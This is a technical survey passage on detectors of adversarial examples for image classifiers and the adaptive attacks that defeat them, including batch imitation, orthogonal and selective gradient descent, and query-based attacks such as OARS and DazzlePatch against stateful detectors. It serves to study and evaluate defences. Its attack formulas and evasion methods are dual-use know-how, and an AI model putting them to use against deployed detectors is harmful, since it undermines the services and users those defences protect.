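Tramèr and colleagues independently presented a similar attack. For each target class they picked one natural image xₜ and minimised ‖Z(x′) − Z(xₜ)‖², at first without considering noise. They used the original code and a wide ResNet, on which Roth's group had reported 71.4% detection. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the test caught 17% of the examples.

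A version of the test that combines ten kinds of noise did worse, catching 10%. Each kind of noise adds a chance of rejecting a natural image by mistake, so each threshold has to be more lenient. When the attackers also matched the logits of noisy copies to the same target, the detection rate fell to 0%.

These results separate two effects that Hosseini and colleagues had combined. Most of the evasion comes from copying the logits of the image without noise, because this removes the excessive confidence. Matching the noisy copies accounts for the rest. A single natural image is also a simpler target than two averaged profiles, and its logits are certain to be ones a natural image can produce. The 0% and 2.2% figures can't be used to rank the attacks, since the networks and noise settings differed. The evidence about retraining comes from the mimicry study, and the attack by Tramèr and colleagues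 confirms that the original implementation fails.

Attackers can also evade tests of hidden activations by imitating natural inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the reverse of the usual problem, in which an image is changed greatly but the classifier still gives it the original label. A test that measured how far an image's activations lay from those of natural images caught every such example on CIFAR-10, but it caught none once the attacker added that distance to the loss. One variant of the test seemed to resist this attack, but only because its threshold had been set on the same data used to fit it, and its actual false positive rate was 77%.

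### Imitating a whole batch

An attacker who imitates natural images one at a time may still produce an unnatural batch. For example, if every "dog" in the batch has nearly the same logits, a test that compares the batch with natural images could detect the lack of variety. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that alters many images together so that their hidden activations vary as those of natural images do.

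The attacker collects a guide set G of natural images that the classifier assigns to the target labels. For a batch X′ of altered images x′ⱼ with target labels tⱼ, the attacker minimises

γ · Σᵢ MMDᵢ(G, X′) + Σⱼ L(x′ⱼ, tⱼ)

MMDᵢ is the maximum mean discrepancy, which Grosse's batch test also used, computed here on the activations at layer i. L is the usual loss for the target label, and γ (gamma) sets the importance of imitation. The attack runs 200 steps of PGD on 250 images at a time, with a budget of 0.03.

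An attack that imitates natural inputs has to match them at every layer. When Kaya and colleagues matched only the fifth layer of a ResNet-50, a test at that layer flagged 3% of batches, but a test at the fourteenth flagged all of them. Matching each adversarial example to a single natural image also failed, as tests at most layers still flagged over 60% of batches. Two images can have similar representations at one layer and quite different ones at another, so a single guide image is hard to match at every layer. The batch attack lets each adversarial image resemble different natural images at different layers.

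### Detection before and after

The strongest batch detector tested was SAMMD, which compares activations in the layer before the logits. It flagged every batch of 30 PGD examples, but less than 1% of batches of 100 examples from the new attack on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. Across three networks and two datasets, the attack changed 94% to 100% of labels as intended. Tests of single layers flagged at most 9% of batches, not far above their false positive rate of up to 5%. SAMMD's highest detection rate against the attack was 28%, with batches of 300 on one network.

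Kaya and colleagues then gave the same adversarial examples to four detectors that judge one image at a time. I-Defender models the natural activations of each class as a mixture of bell curves, and JTLA compares an image with its nearest natural neighbours at every layer. The table shows the share of natural images each detector must reject to catch 95% of adversarial examples. A detector that guesses at random would have to reject 95% of natural images.

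| Detector | PGD | Batch imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Logit-noise test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

All four detectors end up close to guessing, but two of the drops are less impressive than they look. JTLA was already poor against PGD, and the logit-noise test started far below the performance that Roth and colleagues reported, for unclear reasons. The logit-noise test lost slightly less of its power to this general attack than to the attacks designed for it, which is a reason to test a detector with both kinds of attack.

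### What imitation costs the attacker

Imitation competes with changing the label when γ is high. On the ResNet-50, with batches of 300, the balance was:

| γ | Attack success | Batches SAMMD flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

At γ = 32, the attack fails to fool the classifier on 3% of examples but avoids nearly all detection. It uses a perturbation budget of 0.03, whereas PGD needed 0.02 for full success. Making 1,000 examples takes 10 minutes instead of 1.5, mostly because the attack runs four times as many steps.

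Larger batches help the defender. SAMMD flagged 78% of batches when it had 1,000 adversarial examples to test and another 1,000 to tune its settings. Attackers also do much worse without access to the classifier. Examples built on one ResNet-50 fooled another ResNet-50 46% of the time, and the best single-layer test flagged 84% of batches of 100.

Imitation was also harder against a classifier trained to resist small changes. The attack depends on small pixel changes causing large changes in the activations, which this kind of training limits. At a budget of 0.03, the attack succeeded on 42% of images, and SAMMD flagged 37% of batches of 300. Raising the budget to 0.07 increased success to 82% and detection to 46%. Imitation still reduced detection compared with PGD, since SAMMD flagged every batch of PGD examples that had the same 42% success rate.

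### USAD, a batch detector of 2026

In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that maximum mean discrepancy mostly detects a shift in the average and misses other traces of an attack. Their detector measures two such traces in the classifier's last hidden layer.

The variance discrepancy compares how widely the activations spread in the incoming batch and in a set of natural images. The spread is 1 minus the average similarity between different images. If it is 0.4 for the natural images and 0.2 for the batch, the discrepancy is (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04. For the covariance discrepancy, USAD adds noise, as the test by Roth and colleagues does. It makes 200 noisy copies of each image, records how their activations vary together, and compares these patterns between the batch and the natural images. USAD combines both measures. Like Grosse's test, it sets its threshold by random regrouping,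 which keeps false alarms at about 5% of natural batches.

Against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, USAD flagged every batch of ten images, while SAMMD flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that raised the classifier's loss and lowered the detector's statistic together, with a separate attack for each version of the detector:

| Batch size | Variance only: PGD / adaptive | Covariance only: PGD / adaptive | USAD: PGD / adaptive |
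|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% / 18.6% | 48.6% / 38.8% | 100% / 81.8% |
| 30 | 100% / 41.6% | 95.8% / 76.8% | 100% / 100% |
| 50 | 100% / 61.4% | 100% / 91.4% | 100% / 100% |

The attack on USAD was weak. It took five steps, each a fifth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. It also gave the two goals equal weight, although the classifier's loss and the detector's statistic are on different scales. Kaya and colleagues, by contrast, used 200 steps and searched for a good γ. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often the attack on USAD fooled the classifier, so its joint success rate is unknown.

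A longer attack in the paper's appendix, a 200-step version of Carlini and Wagner's method, did better, and USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches of 50. The weights were again fixed in advance, so a tuned attack might lower that rate further. Some of the drop may come from the small size of the changes rather than from successful imitation, because the mean L2 distortion was just 0.072, when a budget of 4/255 allows up to 0.87, and there is no matching run without the detector term. The claim that USAD withstands adaptive attacks therefore rests mainly on the five-step test.

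An attacker can also evade a batch detector without imitating anything, by hiding a few adversarial examples among natural images. Zhou and colleagues tested this with ordinary PGD examples at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In batches of 50 images, USAD flagged 65% of batches with five adversarial images, 15% of those with two, and 5% of those with one, which is no higher than its false alarm rate. It flagged 6.7% of batches of 1,000 that contained ten adversarial images.

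## Four detectors broken by separating the two goals

Zhou and colleagues attacked USAD using the traditional weighted sum of the two goals. Bryniarski and colleagues (ICLR 2022) argue that the sum itself can make an attack fail, so that a weak detector looks strong. They devised two attacks that pursue the goals separately and used them on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. At an L∞ budget of 0.031 and a false positive rate of 5%, they reached a 100% success rate against all four.

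### Why a single weight may not suit the whole search

An attacker who minimises L + λg, the classifier's loss plus the weighted detector score, follows the gradient ∇L + λ∇g. Whether a step lowers both L and g depends on the lengths of the two gradients and the angle between them.

In an example image with only two pixels, suppose the classifier's gradient ∇L is (1, 0) and the detector's gradient ∇g is (−0.8, 0.6). The attacker subtracts a small multiple of a step from the image. The classifier's loss and the detector's score each fall in proportion to the dot product of the step and their own gradient (the sum of the products of matching entries). The dot product of the two gradients is −0.8, so a step along ∇L alone raises the detector's score by 0.8 for each unit it lowers the classifier's loss.

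With the weighted sum, the step is (1 − 0.8λ, 0.6λ). It lowers the classifier's loss by 1 − 0.8λ and the detector's score by λ − 0.8, so both fall only if λ is between 0.8 and 1.25. Suppose that later in the search the detector's gradient is ten times as long, (−8, 6). Both now fall only if λ is between 0.08 and 0.125. Using λ = 1 there would raise the classifier's loss by 7 and move the image back towards its true label.

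Bryniarski and colleagues argue in general terms that the attacker doesn't know beforehand which values of λ will lead to an adversarial example, though one could work them out from the finished example. The loss is also not convex, so λ has to be right at both the start and the end of the search, and there may be no value that is right at both.

A badly chosen λ leads to what they call perturbation waste, where the attack goes much further than necessary on one goal while the other remains unmet. For example, the detector may accept any image with a score below 0, and the attack may have lowered the score to −5 while the classifier still labels the image a cat. Some of the budget used to lower the score from 0 to −5 could have gone toward changing the label.

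The waste can also go the other way. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a detector that a defender can keep when switching classifiers. It tests the detector with four attacks on the classifier and detector together, with both weights set to 1 in every experiment. Three of the attacks raise the classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability of the true label. The slope of this loss with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.001 when the classifier is 99.9% sure of the right label and 0.999 when p has fallen to 0.1%. Other things being equal, the attack therefore pushes for a wrong label about a thousand times harder once the classifier is thoroughly fooled than at the start. This imbalance may partly explain the detector's average AUC of 0.877 in these tests.

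### Selective gradient descent

The simpler of the two new attacks follows one gradient at a time:

step = ∇L, if f(x) ≠ t

step = ∇g, if f(x) = t

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a cat "dog" follows the classifier's gradient until the label changes, then follows the detector's gradient to lower its score. If a step changes the label back to "cat", the next step follows the classifier's gradient again. The search moves back and forth across the edge of the "dog" region while the detector's score falls. This method needs no λ, and because it never adds the two gradients together, a large one cannot outweigh a small one.

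Carlini and Wagner's combined function G had a similar effect, but it needs the detector's output and the classifier's logits to be on similar scales.

The selective rule checks only the label, so once the image has the label the attacker wants, the attacker keeps lowering the detector's score even if the detector already accepts the image. The extra margin is useful if the defender might choose a stricter threshold. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) instead drops the detector's loss once the detector accepts the image. When neither goal has been met, its formula adds the two losses with equal weight, so that part of the search uses a weighted sum again.

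### Orthogonal gradient descent

Selective descent wastes steps when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because each step undoes much of the previous one. In the two-pixel example, a step along ∇L lowers the classifier's loss by 1 and raises the detector's score by 0.8. The next step, along ∇g, lowers the score by 1 and raises the loss by 0.8. After both steps, the loss and the score have each fallen by only 0.2.

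Real detectors can produce conflicts this strong. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for evading one part of their detector, on 1,000 adversarial examples. The cosine of the angle, which is −1 for opposite directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, had a median of −0.762, compared with −0.8 in the two-pixel example, and was negative for 99.8% of the adversarial examples.

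Orthogonal descent removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

step = ∇L − [(∇L · ∇g) / (∇g · ∇g)] ∇g, if f(x) ≠ t

step = ∇g − [(∇g · ∇L) / (∇L · ∇L)] ∇L, if f(x) = t

In the example, ∇L · ∇g is −0.8 and ∇g · ∇g is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. The first step is (1, 0) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, 0.48). Its dot product with ∇g is −0.288 + 0.288 = 0, so a small enough step doesn't change the detector's score. The classifier's loss still falls by 0.36.

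The paper's 2021 preprint prints this formula incorrectly. In the first line it subtracts the part of ∇g that lies along ∇L, which gives (1, 0) − (−0.8, 0) = (1.8, 0). This is a longer step in the original direction and would raise the detector's score by 1.44. According to the sentence below the formula, the result is orthogonal to ∇g, which is true of the version given here. Lapid and colleagues repeat the misprint, so anyone who programs the attack should check that the result's dot product with ∇g is zero.

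Even the correct step keeps the detector's score only approximately constant, because the score is a curved function and a large step can change it. The usual L∞ version of PGD keeps only the sign of each entry in the step, which turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1) and raises the detector's score by 0.2. Clipping the image to the budget can also change the step's direction. If the gradients are exactly opposite, the projected step is zero and the attacker cannot move.

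In the example, if every step has length 1, the two orthogonal steps are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). They lower the loss and the score by 0.6 each, three times as much as selective descent does. However, the two steps of either method add up to a move in the same direction, which is also the direction of the weighted sum with λ = 1. When the gradients are equally long and don't change, separating the goals therefore takes fewer steps but uses just as much of the budget. It helps more when the gradients differ in length, when their lengths change during the search, or when one goal has already been met.

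### The four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector, and picked a random wrong label as the target for each image. They had the designers' code and models for three of the detectors and rebuilt the fourth.

The honeypot defence in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), by Shawn Shan and colleagues, plants weaknesses in the classifier for attackers to find. The designers train the classifier with hidden patterns, called trapdoors, that push any image towards a particular label. On CIFAR-10, each label had five sets of randomly selected 3-by-3 squares. An attacker who follows the gradient towards "dog" is likely to reproduce the trapdoor for "dog", because that is the easiest way to get the label. The defender records the average activations that the trapdoor causes and rejects any image whose activations point in too similar a direction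 to that average. The defender also ignores a random sample of neurons to make the comparison less predictable.

The trap works on an attacker who doesn't know about it. The one-step attack from the panda example cut the classifier's accuracy from 87% to 6%, but the detector recognised the altered images with an AUC of 0.994. An attacker who included the detector in the search could find other changes to the image that produced the label without triggering the trap. The original evaluation had reported a success rate of 2% at a budget of 0.01, and orthogonal descent raised it to 100%.

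Dense layer analysis, by Philip Sperl and colleagues, resembles Metzen's subnetwork. A second network classifies the image as natural or adversarial using the activations of the classifier's dense layers, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Sperl and colleagues trained it on activations from both kinds of image and tested it against five well-known attacks. The lowest accuracy they reported for any attack was 73.9%.

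The sensitivity inconsistency detector, by Jinyu Tian and colleagues, compares two classifiers. Its designers assume that adversarial examples lie near strongly curved parts of a class boundary, where a small shift of the boundary changes the label, and that natural images lie further away. They therefore build a second classifier with the same structure as the first but with a wavelet transform in front of it, which separates coarse from fine detail and reweights them. For each class i, the detector looks at the difference

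Sᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(x) − F′ᵢ(x)

where F and F′ are the predictions of the two classifiers. If the first gives "dog" 90% and the second 87%, the difference is 0.03 and the image looks natural. If the second gives it only 30%, the difference is 0.60. To evade the detector, the attacker needs an image that both classifiers see in much the same way. The designers had reported an AUC of at least 0.95 against every attack they tried.

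The last detector uses methods from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. Jiayang Liu and colleagues reasoned that an attack, like a hidden message, disturbs the relation between neighbouring pixels. One of their two sets of features, called SPAM, starts with the difference between each pixel and the next. A row with the values 100, 101, 103 and 103 gives the differences −1, −2 and 0. SPAM then estimates the probability of each difference given the one before it, here −2 after −1 and 0 after −2. With differences from −3 to 3, there are 7 × 7 = 49 such probabilities. SPAM averages them separately over the four horizontal and vertical directions and over the four diagonal ones, which gives 98 numbers per image. Small images contain too few pixel pairs for reliable estimates, so Liu and colleagues used ImageNet.

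The counting step blocks the gradient, much as SafetyNet's quantisation does. Bryniarski's team replaced each count with a sum that changes smoothly with the pixels. To count the differences near 2, they added up those differences and divided by 2, so 2.1, 2.0 and 2.2 give 6.3 / 2, or about 3.

Bryniarski and colleagues also replaced the final classifier, an ensemble of simple linear classifiers written in Matlab, with a three-layer neural network trained on the same SPAM features. They left out the designers' second, more complex set of features, which they expected to help only marginally. The attack therefore shows that SPAM features don't reliably reveal adversarial examples, but it doesn't directly test the complete original system.

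### Results at two budgets

The table gives success rates in percent. Rows marked "original" show the rates Bryniarski and colleagues take from the designers' own evaluations, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Detector | Attack | SR@5, ε = 0.01 | SR@50, ε = 0.01 | SR@5, ε = 0.031 | SR@50, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Original | 2 | – | – | – |
| | Orthogonal | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
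| | Selective | 99.8 | 50.5 | 99.6 | 62.8 |
| Dense layer analysis | Original | at most 13 | – | – | – |
| | Orthogonal | 37.4 | 16.3 | 100 | 71.8 |
| | Selective | 83 | 44.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Original | at most 9 | – | – | – |
| | Orthogonal | 93.1 | 76.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
| | Selective | 91.1 | 49.1 | 100 | 88.6 |
| Steganalysis (rebuilt) | Original | 3 | – | 3 | – |
| | Orthogonal | 98.8 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

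The paper's text gives a success rate above 99.9% against the honeypot "even at a 50% false positive rate", which contradicts the 92% and 93% in its results table. The steganalysis detector processed only one image per second, so the team ran only the orthogonal attack on it.

If a detector can't tell adversarial examples from natural images, a threshold that rejects half of the natural images will also reject about half of the adversarial ones, so SR@50 will be about 50%. The 54% against the steganalysis detector is close to this level, and the detector's AUC was almost exactly 0.5. The attack could hardly lower an image's score below that of the unmodified photograph. The orthogonal attack on the honeypot exceeded 50% because the detector rated most of the attack's examples as more natural than a typical natural image.

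Some robustness remains at the smaller budget, ε = 0.01, most clearly with dense layer analysis. The better attack failed against it on 17% of images at a 5% false positive rate and on 56% at a 50% rate. The detector may not account for all of these failures. This budget lets a pixel change by only about 2.5 of its 255 levels, so a targeted attack may fail to change the label even without a detector. The published figures don't show how often that happens.

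Which attack works better depends on the detector. With a strict threshold, orthogonal descent did far better than selective descent against the honeypot and the sensitivity inconsistency detector. Against dense layer analysis, selective descent did as well or better in every setting, and its SR@5 at the small budget was more than double that of orthogonal descent. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the reversal. The two gradients may have been almost opposite there, in which case the projection would have left orthogonal descent with only a small gradient, but they didn't report the angle. A defender who ran only the orthogonal attack would have concluded that the system resists 63% of attacks at the small budget, when it resists at most 17%.

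The increases over the original figures do not isolate the benefit of separating the goals. Sperl's team, for instance, had tested dense layer analysis with standard attacks, so the rise from at most 13% to 83% also reflects an attacker who takes the detector into account. Isolating the benefit would require a comparison with an attack that uses a weighted sum of the two goals and a carefully chosen λ, which the case studies do not include.

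### Later tests on other detectors

Lapid and colleagues tested both attacks on 18 simple detectors. They made these by training six standard image networks on each of three datasets to tell natural images from PGD examples. Every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD, but the new attacks reduced the AUC to zero for most of them, far worse than guessing. The mean SR@5 was about 84% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on both house-number photographs and a 50-class part of ImageNet, and the two attacks' rates never differed by more than three percentage points. The budget was 16/255, twice the larger of the two budgets in the 2021 study.

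They then retrained the detectors on examples from orthogonal descent, and SR@5 at the same budget fell to 6% or less. At other budgets it reached 17%, and it generally rose as the budget shrank. This should not happen with a perfect attack, because an attacker with a large budget can also make any change that a smaller budget allows. The search must therefore have missed some successful examples at 16/255, so the true success rate there is higher than the measured one.

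More elaborate detectors have held up better against orthogonal descent. BEYOND, the detector in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2022), makes altered copies of an image and checks whether they get the same label and have similar representations in a separate network trained without labels. The RLT detector of Yun and colleagues uses only the protected classifier. One part tries to reconstruct earlier layers' activations from the last layer's, and large errors concentrated in a few layers suggest an attack. The other applies learned transformations to the image and checks whether the prediction changes more than the activations would suggest.

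Yun and colleagues report robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the joint success rate. Converted into joint success rates, their CIFAR-10 results for orthogonal descent are:

| Detector | ε = 0.01, 5% false positives | ε = 0.01, 50% false positives | ε = 8/255, 5% false positives | ε = 8/255, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | 11.6% | 1.2% | 86.2% | 51.8% |
| RLT | 24.6% | 0.4% | 66.3% | 19.2% |

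Both detectors resist the attack at the small budget, but at 8/255 it defeats them on most images unless the defender accepts a very high false positive rate. The same comparison lists the four older detectors' results against orthogonal descent only. It lists a robust accuracy of 62.6% for dense layer analysis at ε = 0.01, although selective descent had already cut it to 17%.

Yun and colleagues also made the missing comparison between orthogonal descent and an ordinary weighted sum, at least for their own detector, RLT. The weighted-sum attack used BPDA for the parts that block gradients, and they tried λ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, its joint success rate was between 77% and 79%, compared with 66% for orthogonal descent. At a 50% false positive rate, it was between 25% and 31%, compared with 19%. The weighted-sum attack also accepted any wrong label and worked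 directly on RLT's final score, so its advantage may not come only from how it combined the goals. Still, the result shows that orthogonal descent isn't a safe upper limit on what an attacker can do.

Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack to a new detector without first considering how that detector works, and note that there are other ways to avoid perturbation waste. Researchers have nevertheless adopted the two attacks as a standard test. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* calls orthogonal descent a benchmark for detectors, and *GeoDetect* (2026), which describes a detector for models that handle images and text, uses selective descent as one of its two adaptive attacks.

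Both BEYOND and RLT do much better when they protect a classifier that was trained on adversarial examples. BEYOND's robust accuracy under orthogonal descent rises from 13.8% to 94.5%, and RLT's under the weighted sum rises from 21–23% to 93–94%. Such a classifier changes its label less readily, so the attacker must use more of the budget on changing the label and has less left for evading the detector. The figures also depend on which attack settings were tried. Against RLT, the weighted sum worked best at λ = 1, with or without the adversarially trained classifier. This was the largest value Yun and colleagues tried, so a larger λ might have worked better.

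## Detectors that watch a sequence of queries

The detectors described so far judge an image, or a batch of images, by its content. A stateful detector also stores earlier queries and checks them for signs that someone is building an adversarial example. It targets attackers who have no access to the classifier's gradients and must learn about the classifier by sending it many nearly identical images. One stateful detector, Blacklight, stopped all eight attacks its designers tried in 2022. A year later, other researchers adapted six attacks to evade it, and the attacks' success rates reached 100%.

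### Attacks that leave a trail

An attacker who sees only the classifier's answers can still estimate a gradient. In an attack called NES, the attacker sends n noisy copies of the current image x and computes

∇L(x) ≈ (1/σn) Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is random noise, σ sets its size, and L is the loss, calculated from the returned probabilities. Copies with a high loss count for more, so the average points in a direction that raises the loss. The attacker takes a small step that way and repeats the process. Other attacks need only the label. In these, the attacker finds an image just across a class boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between the original and a misclassified image, then tries images near it.

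In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured about 1,200 queries per image on CIFAR-10 and 12,400 on ImageNet for HopSkipJump (HSJA), an attack that uses only the model's output labels. Across eight attacks, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two random natural images. Stochastic substitute training, with up to 900 checks per image, would also produce a long series of similar queries.

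*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector to use an account's sequence of queries. The detector measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account. If that distance is below a threshold, the service bans the account. The threshold would flag 0.1% of the training images.

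The detector needs about 50 similar queries before it can act, so an attacker can keep changing accounts. In one attack that Li and colleagues traced, the detector flagged 6 of 328 queries, and the other 322 answers were enough to complete the attack. Pooling queries from all accounts would solve the problem of account switching, but with a million stored images each check took 12 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the classifier.

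### How Blacklight compares images

Blacklight pools queries from all accounts and compares them quickly. It first quantises the image by adding a secret random number to each pixel value, wrapping the result around at 255 and sorting it into steps of 50. If the secret number is 37, a value of 120 becomes 157 and falls into the step from 150 to 199. Every original value from 113 to 162 falls into the same step.

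Blacklight then lays out the quantised values in a row and computes a hash of every run of 20 neighbours. A hash is a code that changes completely if any part of its input changes, and nobody can feasibly recover the input from it. A CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values give 3,053 overlapping runs. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images have mostly the same hashes in their fingerprints, but an attacker can't predict which hashes Blacklight will keep. Blacklight flags a query if more than 25 of its 50 hashes match any stored fingerprint.

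A rough calculation shows how similar two images must be for Blacklight to flag the second. If every value changes by 1 level out of 255, each has about a 2% chance of landing in a different step. A run of 20 values then has a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance of keeping its hash, so about 33 of the 50 hashes match and Blacklight flags the query. If every value changes by 3 levels, the chance falls to 0.94²⁰, or 29%, so only about 15 hashes match and Blacklight does not flag the query.

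The service rejects flagged queries but does not ban the account, because an attacker can easily open new accounts and a mistaken ban harms an honest user much more than one refused query. Storage is finite, so the service also has to clear the memory periodically, for example once a day.

### Blacklight's own tests

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on four image classifiers against eight attacks, allowing up to 100,000 queries per image, and no attack succeeded. Blacklight typically flagged an attack within 2 to 8 queries, although it took 18 to 42 to flag a slow attack called Boundary. An attacker who stopped at every rejection and waited for the daily reset would have needed 1,092 days with the fastest attack.

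Attackers who knew Blacklight's design also failed, even when they knew the step size and the length of the runs. The changes that got their queries past Blacklight were so large that the answers no longer helped the search. However, in an idealised simulation where the attacker learned the exact gradient from each query, Blacklight missed 19% of attacks that used PGD. PGD's fixed steps may have been enough to change most of the hashes.

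False alarms were rare in most tests. Blacklight flagged 0.37% of Flickr photographs that shared a search keyword and 1.74% of frames taken from videos. The researchers first removed exact duplicates, which made up about 1.3% of the Flickr photographs. A service whose users send the same picture twice would have to handle those cases separately.

### Rejections as a source of information

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, observed that an attacker can learn about the detector's threshold from each rejection. Their method, oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling (OARS), uses this information in two ways.

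The attacker first tries different amounts of noise to find the smallest amount at which the detector rarely rejects queries, because larger noise gives a less precise gradient. If the detector still rejects a query, the attacker discards it and draws another. The attacker uses the same approach to set the size of each step and to decide when to stop halving the distance to a class boundary.

Earlier attackers rotated, shifted or zoomed each query at random, a method called query blinding. It mostly failed because the changes disrupted the attacker's search for an adversarial example as well as the detector. OARS adapts the changes to the detector in use, even though the attacker doesn't know which detector that is.

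Without OARS, all six attacks had a 0% success rate against Blacklight. The table gives success rates and mean query counts for four of them with OARS. The figures without a detector come from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Query Provenance Analysis*, ran the standard attacks on the same classifiers.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, no detector | CIFAR-10, Blacklight | ImageNet, no detector | ImageNet, Blacklight |
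|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100%, 707 | 99%, 1,540 | 99%, 14,324 | 100%, 10,551 |
| HSJA | 100%, 1,246 | 82%, 1,615 | 100%, 13,237 | 50%, 27,620 |
| SurFree | 100%, 167 | 81%, 145 | 100%, 645 | 93%, 1,006 |
| Boundary | 100%, 605 | 98%, 3,302 | 100%, 6,468 | 38%, 4,262 |

The Boundary attack's average query count on ImageNet is lower against Blacklight, but the average includes only successful attempts. The attack failed on 62% of images, which probably would have needed the most queries. A mean query count is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

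The extra queries are inexpensive. At commercial prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Feng and colleagues estimate an added cost of under $1 for NES on CIFAR-10 and about $18 for HSJA on ImageNet. Against the older detector that bans accounts, the standard attacks succeeded without OARS on 98% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, using between 2 accounts (for the Square attack) and 21 (for HSJA).

A stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA, a similar detector that uses a different kind of hash, left success rates between 63% and 95%.

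### Judging the whole sequence

Shaofei Li's group built a detector called QPA to counter OARS. An OARS attacker makes each query different enough from earlier ones to avoid detection, but the queries as a whole are still unusually similar to one another. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one and adds up the similarities within each linked group. If an attacker sends 200 queries, each with a similarity of 0.3 to an earlier one, the total is about 60, while two similar holiday photographs from an ordinary user might reach 0.6. A small neural network then checks whether a suspicious group has the branching shape of an attack.

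OARS had an average success rate of 4.08% against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. QPA had a false positive rate of 0.04%, but it responds more slowly because it needs about 20 queries to detect an attack.

*AdvQDet* (2024) instead improves the comparison of individual images by training an image encoder to give similar codes to all images made from the same original, even when an attacker tries to prevent this. The paper reports average detection rates of 97% within three queries and 99% within five. When the detector flags a query, it returns the stored answer for the earlier image that the query matched.

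### DazzlePatch

Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested three detectors that they describe as claiming complete robustness to OARS: QPA, AdvQDet and GWAD, a 2025 detector that looks for patterns in how successive queries change. For QPA this overstates the claim, since its designers had reported 4.08%. The researchers, most of them at Birmingham City University, propose five checks for any stateful detector:

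- Measure its false alarms.
- Test it with an L∞ budget.
- Restart the attack several times from different random starting points.
- Try several realistic perturbation budgets.
- Design an attack against the detector itself.

GWAD failed against the Square attack, which was not designed to evade it. The attack changes random blocks of pixels and keeps the changes that help. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, it succeeded on 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images, and GWAD flagged only 8.7% of its queries. Nearly all of the resulting adversarial examples also met the L2 limit that GWAD's designers had used. With a budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of images, but only 14.9% of images met that limit.

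Against QPA, the Square attack succeeded on 1% of images with L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, and on 32.5% with an L∞ budget of 0.05. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm. But an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows an L2 change of up to 19.4 on an ImageNet image, so the larger budget may explain much of the increase.

AdvQDet held up much better, and DazzlePatch was designed to evade it. The attacker surrounds the centre of the target image with a border from another photograph, using a new photograph for each query so that the queries look like different pictures. Once the attacker finds a change to the centre that fools the classifier, they restore the original border to keep the final image within the budget. Because this can bring back the correct label, the attacker first keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, which increased success in one run from 13.5% to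 21%.

The table shows results on 200 ImageNet images. Each run used up to 700 queries, and an image counts as a success if any run up to that point fooled the system. The budget started at 0.05 and increased in later runs. The Square attack here changes 150 or 170 blocks at a time.

| Detector | Runs | Largest budget | Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
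| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 59.5% | 34.5% | – |
| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 67.5% | 54.5% | – |
| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 96.0% | 87.5% | – |
| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The 75.5% is the total from 22 runs at three budgets. At 0.05, the budget originally used for AdvQDet, DazzlePatch reached 39% after ten runs. OARS stayed at 0% in the paper's supplement, even after four restarts.

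Ali and colleagues suggest random cropping as a remedy. It cuts away part of the border, which makes AdvQDet rate the queries as more similar. An attacker can respond by using 5,000 queries instead of 700, more border images and a smaller central patch, which raised success in a single run from 11% to 17%.

### Queries, accounts and false alarms

AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the Square attack's queries, which leaves about two unflagged queries in a run of 700. Square still succeeded on 14% of images in one run and 49% after 22 runs. These successes were probably closer to lucky guesses than to the results of a search, because two answers give an attacker almost no information to guide a search. A detector that looks for repeated queries has little chance of stopping a first guess. Reporting how many queries the system answered distinguishes these successes from real failures of detection.

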